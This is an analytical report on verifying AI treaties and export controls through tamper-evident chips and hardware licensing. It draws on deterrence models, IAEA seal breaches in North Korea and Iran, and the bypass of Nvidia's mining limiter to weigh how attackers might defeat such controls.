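The bottom row is Iklé's most awkward case. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) describes his distinction between restorative and punitive responses. A restorative response puts the military situation back to where it would have been without the treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view of this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". L in the formula is then zero, and nothing short of certain discovery deters cheating. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than if there had never been a treaty, for example because its rival assumes the worst and rearms. But the rival also has to pay to rearm, and Iklé doubted that democracies would be willing to.

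The cost of cheating slightly lowers the chance of discovery needed to deter it. A state that has to set up a secret laboratory, pay the engineers and hide the power bill loses that money whether or not it is caught. If the cost is C, the condition becomes q > (G − C) / (G + L). With a gain of 100, no loss when caught and a cost of 20, the treaty deters cheating once q is above 80%. Better hardware can therefore help both by raising the chance of discovery and by making each chip more expensive to alter.

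Governments have a long record of detecting treaty violations and doing very little about them. *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* (Ranger, 1987) describes how the Italian heavy cruiser Gorizia put into the British dockyard at Gibraltar in 1936 after an explosion on board. The British measured the ship and found it at least 10% over the 10,000 tons that the Washington Naval Treaty allowed. But Britain wanted better relations with Italy and its signature on a new naval treaty, so officials discussed a protest and then dropped it. In 1987 American congressmen visited a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The Senate voted 93 to 2, and the House 428 to 0, that the radar was a violation. When a television interviewer asked Secretary of State George Shultz what the government was doing about it, he answered that it told the Soviets the radar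 was a violation.

*New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) counts the same radar as a success, because sustained diplomacy eventually got the Soviet Union to dismantle it. Both accounts can be right, since the response came late and the Soviet Union lost only a radar it should never have built and the money spent on it. Ifft calls effective responses "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank with a hawkish view of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations in order to protect the arms control process itself.

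Part of the remedy is to decide on the response in advance. Ranger's best example is a US naval law of the 1930s that authorised new battleships only if another signatory of the 1936 naval treaty began building replacements first. One did, and the Navy built two. An AI treaty could suspend one side's cap if more than a set number of the other side's enclosures had unreported cuts. Resuming large training runs would be easier in one respect than rearming in 1961. Iklé worried that voters wouldn't pay for the response, whereas AI companies would probably be glad to pay for the training runs themselves. The danger may instead be that a government under pressure from its own companies will be too quick to call a cracked seal a breach.

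If the United States and China had a treaty on AI, each would feel directly threatened by the other's cheating and so have more reason to respond to it. Roberts found that in treaties with many members, most governments took little interest in violations that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern states did little about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's. Roberts also found that American allies often distrusted American evidence of violations. A cut enclosure that inspectors from both countries have photographed together would be harder to dismiss than a satellite image or an intercepted phone call.

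Some states might not mind the consequences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first volume of the flexHEG study, argues for having the option of chips that enforce rules by themselves, because deterrence can fail with groups that are indifferent to punishment or states powerful enough to resist it. It calls for enclosures that could withstand highly motivated states, but notes that early versions may have to compromise on security. If no response would matter to a treaty partner, L is close to zero for it and tamper evidence won't deter it.

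### A model of two rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie put the whole question into a simple game in an appendix to the third volume. Two states or blocs have an agreement on AI, and each can keep it or secretly break it. As soon as one side detects a breach, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without restrictions. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth W and losing it is worth 0. The race may also end in a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI systems, which is worth 0 to both and has probability c. P is the chance that the side that cheated first wins the race if there is no catastrophe. A cheater can then expect

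W × (1 − c) × P

and the agreement is stable if this comes to less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie use W = 1.5 and c = 10% as reasonable values. The expression becomes 1.35 × P, so the agreement is stable as long as the first cheater's chance of winning is below 74%, which they round to 75% in the main text. Stability is easier to achieve if the prize is smaller or the risk of catastrophe is higher. In the main text, they mistakenly require winning to be worth at least 1.5 times as much as the agreement. The appendix has the correct condition, at most 1.5 times, since a bigger prize makes cheating more tempting.

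The appendix contains an error. It gives c > 1/W as the condition for the agreement to be stable whatever the cheater's chance of winning, but setting P to 1 in the formula gives c > 1 − 1/W. The two conditions are the same only when W is 2. If winning were worth three times as much as the agreement, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed two thirds, not the one third that the printed condition requires.

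They defend their value for the prize, W, as a compromise. A government that mainly wants to keep what it has would put W near 1, while one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10. For the risk of catastrophe, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They assume the risk would be higher in an uncontrolled race.

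The result is sensitive to the prize, W. With W = 2 and the same 10% risk, the cheater's chance of winning must stay below 56% for the agreement to hold. If W is above about 2.2, a race with equal odds is worth more than the agreement, so even catching the cheater instantly wouldn't deter cheating. A higher risk of catastrophe can offset a larger prize. With W = 2 and a one in three risk, the limit is back at 75%.

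Inspection quality affects the model only through P. Suppose that a cheater has an even chance of winning the race that follows if the other side catches it in time, and is sure to win otherwise. The agreement then holds if the chance of catching a cheater in time is above 52% with the first set of values, or above 89% with a prize of 2. The inspectors who checked 300 chips and missed half of the altered ones had a 78% chance of catching the cheater, which is enough in the first case but not in the second.

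The model also partly addresses Iklé's concern. The injured side's response is only restorative, since it just leaves the agreement. But the cheater still ends up worse off than under the agreement, because the race it returns to is dangerous. With the first set of values, the agreement is worth 1 and an even race about 0.68. The more a government fears an uncontrolled race, the more it stands to lose from being caught.

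Aarne and Petrie also use the model to compare two kinds of treaty, one in which the chips only report and one in which they enforce common rules that no single state can change. They conclude that the reporting treaty would probably be more stable, provided that it removes the dangers as long as the checks work. If one side cheats on the reporting treaty, the other has unrestricted chips and can respond immediately. If one side finds a way to disable the enforcing chips, the other is still bound by its own, and the cheater's lead grows while the victim's engineers try to catch up. So a stronger mechanism may make cheating more rewarding for whoever breaks it first. But if the reporting treaty collapsed, both sides could switch all their chips to forbidden work overnight.

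The model assumes that the injured side always responds to a detected breach, which Iklé doubted. It also assumes that there are no false alarms, that cheating costs nothing, and that a small suspicious experiment counts the same as a secret data centre. It treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie point out isn't realistic, since most governments would rather lose to other humans than to machines. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on the cheater's chance of winning would fall from 74% to 68%. The two sides also start level in the model, but a state that is already far ahead might not sign unless its rival offered it something extra. Finally, each government acts on its own estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so the survey of researchers won't restrain a government that puts the risk at 1%.

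### When only the cheater knows that the seal has failed

All these calculations use a chance of detection that nobody can look up. In 1985 SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, described verification as serving to deter violations through a credible threat of discovery and to build confidence in the treaty. Deterrence depends on what the would-be cheater believes about the seals, and confidence depends on what its partner believes. A state that has found a traceless way to open the enclosures knows it no longer risks detection. Its partner keeps visiting, finds the 300 chips it checks intact, and becomes more confident each time.

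The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* describes the worst case as an agreement that is hard to verify and whose members don't properly understand that weakness. They develop a false sense of security and neglect other defences. For AI chips, this may be the most serious objection to settling for a breakable mechanism. Treaty partners can plan around a mechanism they both know to be 78% reliable, with more inspections or a lower cap, but not if one side has defeated it and the other still believes it is 95% reliable.

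So the partners have to keep testing their own seals by attacking them. Aarne and Petrie would let outside security researchers obtain randomly chosen devices to test new attacks on. They also suggest that each bloc design and build the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so that the designers have a strong incentive to make them hard to defeat and the owners have no inside knowledge of their flaws. They would not extend this to the processor inside that checks the rules, because its designer might be able to switch off the other side's chips. Alternatively, one enclosure could go inside another, with each bloc making one of them. A cheater would then have to open and restore both without a trace, including the one its rival had designed. Aarne and Petrie think the proposal could still be viable even if such duplication doubled the cost of the protection, for example from 5% of the chip's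 price to 10%.

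## What arms control inspections show about seals and open breaches

Governments have relied on breakable seals for decades, and past breaches offer a test of the claim that tampering will alert other governments and provoke a response. IAEA inspectors seal and film countries' nuclear material, and Ansari models tamper-evident AI chips on their work. North Korea and Iran have both removed the agency's seals and cameras. If the claim is right, other governments should have noticed promptly and responded in a way that a would-be cheater would fear.

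### What the seals are for

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most states have promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, that their uranium and plutonium stay in peaceful use. Inspectors measure a batch of material once, then seal its container or aim a camera at it. If the seal is intact on the next visit, they can assume the contents haven't changed. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Many seals are little more than a tag on a wire, and anyone with wire cutters can get through one. If someone has cut the seal, inspectors have to measure the material again to know what is in the container.

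The standard safeguards agreement aims to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. In its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to increase as detection improves. The IAEA does put numbers on "significant" and "in time". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for production losses. The conversion time is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

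| Starting material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same, as pure chemical compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors plan their visits so that the time they need to detect a diversion roughly matches the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American think tank.

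### Seals that testers could defeat

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years attacking commercial and government seals. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports that the team defeated all 79 types it covers with quick, low-tech methods. Some of these types were in use or under consideration for nuclear security. Expensive seals did not reliably do better than cheap ones. *Nuclear safeguards and security* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2005) reports that the team had by then studied hundreds of types, at least 20 of them in nuclear use somewhere in the world, and had defeated all of those too. High-tech electronic seals were often easier to defeat than simple mechanical ones.

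Seals stayed in use partly because the team thought many of them needed only cheap changes or more careful use. Los Alamos National Laboratory also pointed out that a seal is only one part of a security programme, so defeating it doesn't defeat the programme. A state that wants to steal sealed plutonium also has to deal with the cameras, falsify the accounts and perhaps leave a dummy behind for the next measurement. In the tests, skilled people only had to defeat a seal on a workbench, which is easier. But the historical record can't settle how often governments have secretly opened seals, because openings that nobody detected were never recorded.

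Johnston and colleagues thought the usual seal design was wrong in principle. An ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of an opening until an inspector arrives, which gives the cheater time to remove the evidence or replace the seal with a fake. They proposed storing a secret in the seal at installation and erasing it as soon as someone opens the seal. An inspector then checks for the secret, which a cheater who has opened the seal can't restore. Their working prototype cost less than $8 in parts. An enclosure that erases an AI chip's keys uses the same idea, and both depend on a sensor detecting the intrusion.

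They also warned that treaty inspectors may have to watch while the host's own staff attach the seals, which gives the staff a chance to cheat at the start. Sealing chips at the factory would avoid that problem but would require trust in the factory. Inspectors can also be a weakness. In 2005 Johnston and colleagues complained that the IAEA did little or no background checking on its employees. A government may find it easier to recruit an inspector than to restore a thousand enclosures after opening them.

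### North Korea cuts the seals

North Korea began admitting inspectors in 1992. They soon found that its nuclear waste didn't match the plutonium it had declared, which suggested it had more. It refused them access to two suspicious sites, and in May 1994 it unloaded its reactor in a way that kept them from working out the reactor's history. In the deal that ended the crisis, North Korea froze the reactor and the plant that could extract plutonium from its fuel, and the United States promised to arrange for new power reactors, with deliveries of fuel oil in the meantime. Inspectors stayed at the Nyongbyon site to watch the freeze.

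In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a separate uranium enrichment programme, and the group building the new reactors suspended oil deliveries. On 12 December North Korea wrote to the IAEA that it was ending the freeze. It asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras and said it would otherwise act alone. The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) reports that North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor on 21 December. The next day they cut those on the pond holding more than 8,000 used fuel rods, and by 24 December they had reached the extraction plant. The last two inspectors were due to leave on 31 December.

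The seals and cameras worked, in that inspectors on site reported the first cuts the same day and nobody disputed them. But North Korea had announced its intentions nine days earlier, so other governments learned little from the cuts. The seals had been more useful in the previous eight years, when they let inspectors account for the used fuel without staying at the storage pond all the time. Nobody can separate the seals' effect in those years from that of the promised oil and reactors.

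The response was slow. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the agency's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council on 12 February 2003, a month after North Korea declared its withdrawal from the NPT. The Council expressed its "concern" on 9 April, 108 days after the cuts at the fuel pond. The IAEA's conversion time for plutonium in used fuel is one to three months. The detection was timely by the agency's own standard, but the conversion time ran out before the Council had agreed on any demand. The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, after North Korea reported a nuclear test.

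In terms of the deterrence inequality, North Korea had little left to lose by cutting the seals, because the other side had already stopped the oil as punishment for the enrichment programme. North Korea gave that as its reason for ending the freeze. Punishing an adversary for covert violations may therefore lead it to violate openly. North Korea may also have wanted everyone to see the cut seals so that it could demand more in the next bargain. It let inspectors put seals back in July 2007 under a new deal, had them removed from the extraction plant in September 2008, and ended all cooperation in April 2009.

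### Iran, from 2006 to the present

In January 2006 Iran gave the IAEA two days to remove seals from centrifuge parts, special metals and manufacturing equipment at its Natanz enrichment site and two related sites. The IAEA (2006) confirmed that Iranian staff then began removing the seals while inspectors watched. Iran argued that the seals covered work it had suspended voluntarily, so resuming it broke no legal obligation.

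This time the response came within a month. On 4 February the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council, which passed six resolutions on the programme by 2010, several of them imposing sanctions. Iran reacted to the referral by cutting back inspections. Within days it told the agency to remove every camera and seal that went beyond its minimum NPT commitments, according to Dawn's *Tehran asks IAEA to remove cameras* (2006).

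The 2015 nuclear deal brought much closer monitoring, including of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments a year later, stopped applying the deal altogether in February 2021, and in June 2022 removed all the cameras and other equipment that the agency had installed under it. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), inspectors lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and will never be able to recover that information. As in North Korea, the equipment was removed after the deal had stopped benefiting the country being inspected. When the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, it based the finding on undeclared nuclear material and sites, not on the missing cameras.

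Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The response was strong, but it also ended the inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the IAEA and Iran signed a deal in Cairo to restart visits, but Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another critical resolution. More American and Israeli attacks followed in February 2026. In June, after the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum on ending the war, the head of the IAEA expected inspections to go ahead, but The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran* reported that Tehran would keep key sites closed until a final agreement.

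Iran's bombed nuclear sites are still closed to inspectors. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran's ambassador to the agency told the board that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The attacks did start the interruption, but they don't fully explain it, because the agency lists ten other declared facilities that the June 2025 strikes left unharmed.

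The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% before the strikes. That contains roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, in a chemical form with a conversion time of one to three weeks. The agency has not checked it for almost 18 months. Satellite pictures showed vehicles coming and going at the entrance to the tunnels where Iran had stored some of it, but not what the vehicles were carrying.

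Iran has repeatedly responded to pressure by admitting fewer inspectors. If other governments ignore a violation, detection becomes a weaker deterrent, but if they punish it, they may lose the ability to monitor the rest of Iran's nuclear program. An AI treaty that depended on visits and voluntary reporting would likewise let each side respond to pressure by restricting the other's monitoring.

### Cheating where there were no seals

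Iraq pursued its main nuclear weapons effort without breaking a seal. It had joined the NPT, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel for its research reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large enrichment programme that Iraq had never declared. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting, in buildings that weren't on the list for inspection.

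Iraq also planned to use its safeguarded reactor fuel. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium and build one bomb quickly, but the war interrupted it. A later inspection would have exposed the plan, and Iraq seems to have accepted this because it hoped to have the bomb by then. A country trying to become an AI superpower might likewise accept being caught later if its training run took only a few weeks.

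Until 1991, safeguards concentrated on whether a state's declarations were correct. The IAEA then also tried to establish whether they were complete, and in 1997 it adopted the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives it more information and access to more places. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) found that the changes after 1991 altered the agency's whole philosophy of verification. The wider powers help only where states accept them, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

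Iran had already shown that seals can miss whole sites. It hid Natanz from the IAEA until an exile group revealed the site in August 2002. On 12 June 2025 it declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and the bombing began on the morning inspectors were due to visit. Inspectors still haven't visited the plant, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

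These cases don't show that the seals failed. Careful checks on declared material probably helped to push the cheating elsewhere, and building a secret enrichment plant costs far more than emptying a container. But the seals couldn't reveal the secret plants, which came to light through a war, an exile group and intelligence work. The AI equivalent of a secret plant is a data centre full of chips that never appeared on the treaty's register.

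### The Biological Weapons Convention

Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case in which imperfect verification still made cheating harder or riskier. It is a poor example because the treaty has never had meaningful verification. The convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. A state that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. Negotiations on a system of declarations and visits collapsed in 2001.

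The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, became one of its three custodians, and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak, but some American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the United States never lodged a formal complaint with the Security Council. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments pressed the Soviet and then Russian governments about it, largely in private, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

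The ban forced the Soviet Union to disguise laboratories, restrict what its own scientists could publish and lie about a fatal accident for 13 years, but the programme still grew. If the convention supports Petrie and Aarne's point, it does so only for legal bans, since this one made secrecy necessary even with nobody checking. It provides little evidence about how well a mediocre checking system would work.

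The Sverdlovsk outbreak shows how a seal could help establish whether a breach occurred. Doctors, diplomats and intelligence analysts argued for years over whether the outbreak was natural, whereas nobody had to argue about the facts when North Korea cut its IAEA seals. The IAEA cases are therefore better evidence than the Biological Weapons Convention for what tamper-evident chips might achieve, though they support the claim that breaches would be detected much more strongly than the claim that states would respond.

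### What carries over to AI chips

An AI treaty could borrow the IAEA's method of fixing a quantity and a time. In the earlier example, a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips for four days, or 400,000 chip-days. If inspectors visit every 120 days, about 3,300 altered chips could finish the run between two visits, so that would be the treaty's significant quantity. In a declared fleet of 100,000, checking 90 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 3,300, provided that inspectors recognise the tampering. A slower cheater with 1,000 altered chips would need 400 days and face three such visits, with a combined chance of discovery of about 93%. A cheater with more than 3,300 would finish before the inspectors came back, so only the enclosures' own alarm could catch the tampering in time. The IAEA similarly distinguishes between diverting material all at once and in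 small amounts over time.

The treaty's significant quantity of chips would be harder to keep up to date than the nuclear one. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful in a bomb in 2040 as it is today, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The chip quantity would have to shrink as they do, and states that might prefer the old figure would have to agree to each revision.

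Scale is another difference. North Korea's frozen site had 15 cameras, and Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. A single large data centre can hold 100,000 chips, each with its own seal. The IAEA can also seal things that nobody needs to touch for years, such as fuel rods in a storage pond. AI chips run hot all day for paying customers, and technicians have legitimate reasons to move, cool and replace them. Broken nuclear seals are rare enough to justify contacting IAEA headquarters about each one, but reports of broken chip enclosures would arrive every week.

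A lost chip is less serious than lost plutonium because it will be obsolete in a few years, while plutonium stays dangerous for thousands. But a gap in monitoring can do more lasting damage with chips than with nuclear fuel. Inspectors who return to a fuel pond can measure the rods again and work out what is missing. At a data centre they can count the chips, but they can't reconstruct what unmonitored chips computed while they were away. The closest nuclear parallel is Iran's centrifuge production, where the International Atomic Energy Agency no longer expects to recover the lost record.

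Constant commercial use also gives the treaty partners a means of pressure that the IAEA never had. Plutonium is just as useful after its seal is cut, and expelling the inspectors does its owner no direct harm. A chip can lose its keys when someone opens it, and its operating licence can expire when it stops reporting. A government that expelled inspectors would then also shut down its own data centres and lose their customers and revenue. This would make it harder for a government to respond to criticism by ending the checks, as Iran has done, but only if the hardware could withstand a government that attacked it openly.

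## Why restrictions on unwilling buyers need stronger chips

A treaty partner is deterred from cheating by the chance, q, that the other side discovers the tampering and responds, and by the loss, L, that follows. An unwilling buyer has let in no inspectors, so q is close to zero. It has no treaty to lose, so L is close to zero too. The buyer will therefore break the chip if the gain exceeds the cost of breaking it.

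A government can still prosecute or blacklist such a buyer. But a company with smuggled servers already took those risks when it acquired them, so opening the servers adds very little risk.

An unwilling buyer also has more time to tamper than a treaty partner. A treaty partner's engineers have to finish and hide their work before the next visit, while a buyer's engineers can study a chip for a year and ruin fifty others learning how it works. Once they have a method, they can probably use it on every chip of the same design and share it with other buyers. The manufacturer may never learn that anyone has defeated its controls, so the controls themselves have to stop the tampering or make it cost more than it is worth.

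### The attacker's sum

Suppose a buyer holds N locked chips. Let F be the one-time cost of finding a method that unlocks them, and u the cost of applying it to each chip. Let V be what a working chip is worth to the buyer over its next best option, which might be a domestic chip or an older foreign one with no lock. Breaking the chips pays when

F/N + u < V

For example, suppose an unlocked chip would leave the buyer $30,000 better off after paying for it, and the best domestic chip would leave it $20,000 better off. V is then $10,000. The table gives the cost per chip, F/N + u, of three invented attacks, each with an F of $20 million.

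| Invented attack | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | Smallest fleet for which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw, u = $10 | $20,010 | $2,010 | $210 | About 2,000 chips |
| Moderate physical work, u = $4,000 | $24,000 | $6,000 | $4,200 | About 3,300 chips |
| Difficult physical work, u = $12,000 | $32,000 | $14,000 | $12,200 | None |

When u, the attack's cost per chip, is low, the attack becomes more profitable as the fleet grows. Raising F, the one-off cost of finding the software flaw, fivefold to $100 million would raise the smallest fleet for which the attack pays to about 10,000 chips. That would stop a small company but not a big one. If u is higher than V, the attacker's gain per chip, the attack loses money on every chip, so attacking a larger fleet loses more. A designer facing large buyers should therefore care more about raising u than raising F.

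Ruined chips also count towards u. Suppose each attempt costs $2,000 in laboratory time and each locked chip cost the buyer $30,000. If nine chips in ten survive the attempt, each working chip costs about $5,600 to unlock. If only seven in ten survive, the cost rises to about $15,700. Making attacks unreliable can therefore protect chips, just as making them slow can.

Copy protection on films and games is a familiar example of a low u, because once one person breaks it, everyone else can copy the file. struct (2024), a blog post critical of the proposals for AI chips, called them conceptually very similar to copy protection. The comparison is fair for a lock that depends on software alone, but weaker for one that an attacker has to defeat with tools, chip by chip.

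### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to restrict what unwilling owners do with its chips. In early 2021, people could earn money by "mining" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, using graphics cards to do repetitive calculations in return for new coins. Miners bought so many consumer cards that gamers struggled to find any. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the software for a new card, the RTX 3060, would recognise Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half, while all other uses would run at full speed.

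Miners had a good financial reason to want the limit removed. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) puts the mining income from Nvidia's fastest consumer card at about $15 a day. The RTX 3060 Ti mined at half that speed, so it would have earned about $7.50 a day. When Nvidia extended the limit to new RTX 3060 Ti cards, it halved that income, which would cost a miner roughly $1,350 per card over a year if prices held.

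Smith and Cutress saw a real chance that the limit wouldn't last long, because miners would "only need to hack one driver" (the software that runs the card). According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman replied that the driver, the chip and the firmware checked one another in a "secure handshake". Nvidia then accidentally published a driver without the limit and quickly withdrew it.

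In May 2021, Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, announced the limit for newly made cards of three more models. Their firmware would not work with older drivers that lacked the limit, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle*. Programmers first restored these cards to about 70% of full speed. On 7 May 2022 the mining software company NiceHash announced that its program could fully unlock some of them, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* described tests in which a card went from 85–88 million to 117 million calculations a second, though some owners of other models saw no improvement. Cards launched in 2022 had a revised limit, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080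 12GB* reported a 90% bypass of it soon afterwards.

The full bypass came about 14 months after the first card with the limit went on sale and just under a year after the improved version. Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, so the limit then served little purpose. The following month Nvidia quietly removed it from a new driver, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

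In the attacker's calculation, F was the time of a few programmers at mining software companies, N was every affected card in the world, and u was the effort each owner spent installing a program. Nvidia also tried to lower V by selling special mining cards, which gave miners a legal alternative. But the fastest of these mined about 30% more slowly than the best gaming card and used more power. Miners also couldn't resell them to gamers.

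The limit partly worked. It reduced miners' earnings for much of a year, and attackers fully bypassed it only four months before Ethereum mining ended. Its task was also harder than that of a licence that turns the whole chip on or off, because it had to detect one kind of work among many. But the attackers were small software companies and hobbyists, far weaker than the opponents that export controls have to withstand.

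### Offline licensing and the fixed set

In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed two mechanisms for exported AI chips. Their report's stated aim was to find technical ways to exempt chips from two of the main US export control categories. If chips could enforce the rules themselves, the government could allow more exports.

The RAND team called the first mechanism, the operating licence described earlier, offline licensing because the chip can check a licence without connecting to the issuer. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, divide it into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. A meter that measured several quantities at once would make tampering easier to spot. When the licence runs out, the throttling action could slow just one function, such as memory transfers, instead of the whole chip.

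CNAS, in its report of the same month, thought operating licences would be useful where officials found that someone had acquired a chip in breach of export controls. The issuer would stop renewing the chip's licence, and officials would need to identify the chip but not locate it.

The fixed set instead restricts connections between chips. A manufacturer groups chips into a pod, where they exchange data at full speed, while links outside the pod are slow. A buyer could run ordinary work on one pod but would struggle to join many pods into the kind of cluster that trains a leading model. The chips would check for added chips or altered firmware and disable themselves if they detected either.

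Both designs assume that the attacker owns the chips and has physical access to them, but they differ in how many chips it must unlock. Under offline licensing, each chip needs its own licence, so the buyer has to unlock every chip it wants to use. With the fixed set, O'Gara and colleagues warn, a few unlocked devices might act as bridges between pods and pass along the averaged results of training. Suppose a pod holds 256 chips and unlocking one costs $12,000, the invented figure that defeated the attacker in the table. If one unlocked chip could connect a whole pod, the cost would be about $47 per useful chip, and a high unlocking cost per device would not be enough to protect the fixed set.

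Training methods that need less communication weaken the fixed set further, because a buyer could link pods over the permitted slow connections without breaking anything. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to affect licensing less. The fixed set is also a problem for honest owners, who constantly have to replace broken chips in large clusters and would need a secure way to add the new ones.

Some of the parts already exist. Many computers check a signature on their firmware before starting and refuse to start if the check fails. O'Gara and colleagues describe this refusal as an extreme throttling action. The H100 can encrypt data passing between it and the rest of the server, though limiting connections between chips would probably also require encrypting the faster links that join them. But in April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as technically plausible but without a working prototype.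 CNAS expected that, once a chip firm had developed the hardware, it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips contained it. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a later policy proposal that uses both mechanisms, suggests staggering the deadlines because some features may need years of research.

### Licensing through a firmware update

A quicker version would use the security features that AI chips already have. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie, who also worked on flexHEG, designed a form of offline licensing that a manufacturer could send out as a firmware update. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six. He thought chips could have it within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware.

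Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in just under a week. Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was only to turn chips on or off, not to judge what they were computing. He thought this limited aim would probably also make the licence simpler than the mining limiter.

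The design involves compromises. If the owner switches a chip off, it loses whatever remains of its current licence. The chip also has to record used licences in memory that the owner can't rewrite, which may hold only tens or hundreds of entries. If the memory held 50 entries and the chip had to last four years, each licence would need to cover about a month. A chip that reached a smuggler the day after a renewal would then work for about another month, or longer if someone had saved up licences. Petrie suggests that, before sending more licences, the issuer could ask for signed proof that the chip had used its old ones.

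Petrie's design mainly targets attacks with a low u, which an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips. He thought physical attacks would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably, and he accepted that the design was "not fully secure" against them. The design is therefore suited to restricting a company that has software engineers but little laboratory equipment. Restricting a national laboratory would require a stronger one.

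A firmware lock also depends on every signed version being free of serious flaws. If one release has a flaw, a willing owner will install the repair, but an unwilling buyer won't, and can keep running the flawed version indefinitely on chips that haven't been updated. The issuer can refuse new licences to those chips, but this has no effect on a chip that no longer needs a licence.

Chips already sold raise a similar problem. Petrie suggested that governments could require owners to install the licensing firmware, or make installation a condition of the warranty or of easy approval for future purchases. None of these measures would work on someone who bought the chips from a smuggler. Smith and Cutress had made the same point about older graphics cards, whose owners could keep the old drivers.

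A buyer also doesn't have to defeat the chip's controls if it can deceive the licence issuer. Petrie notes that using smuggled chips would require false licence applications, and a front company with convincing papers might get licences that way. Random inspections could expose the fraud, but only where inspectors have access.

### Thousands of small locks

A firmware lock depends on a few critical points. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the lock across the whole chip instead. Designers would scatter thousands of small "security blocks" among the circuits that do the calculating. Each block would perform a simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right, only while it had a current licence.

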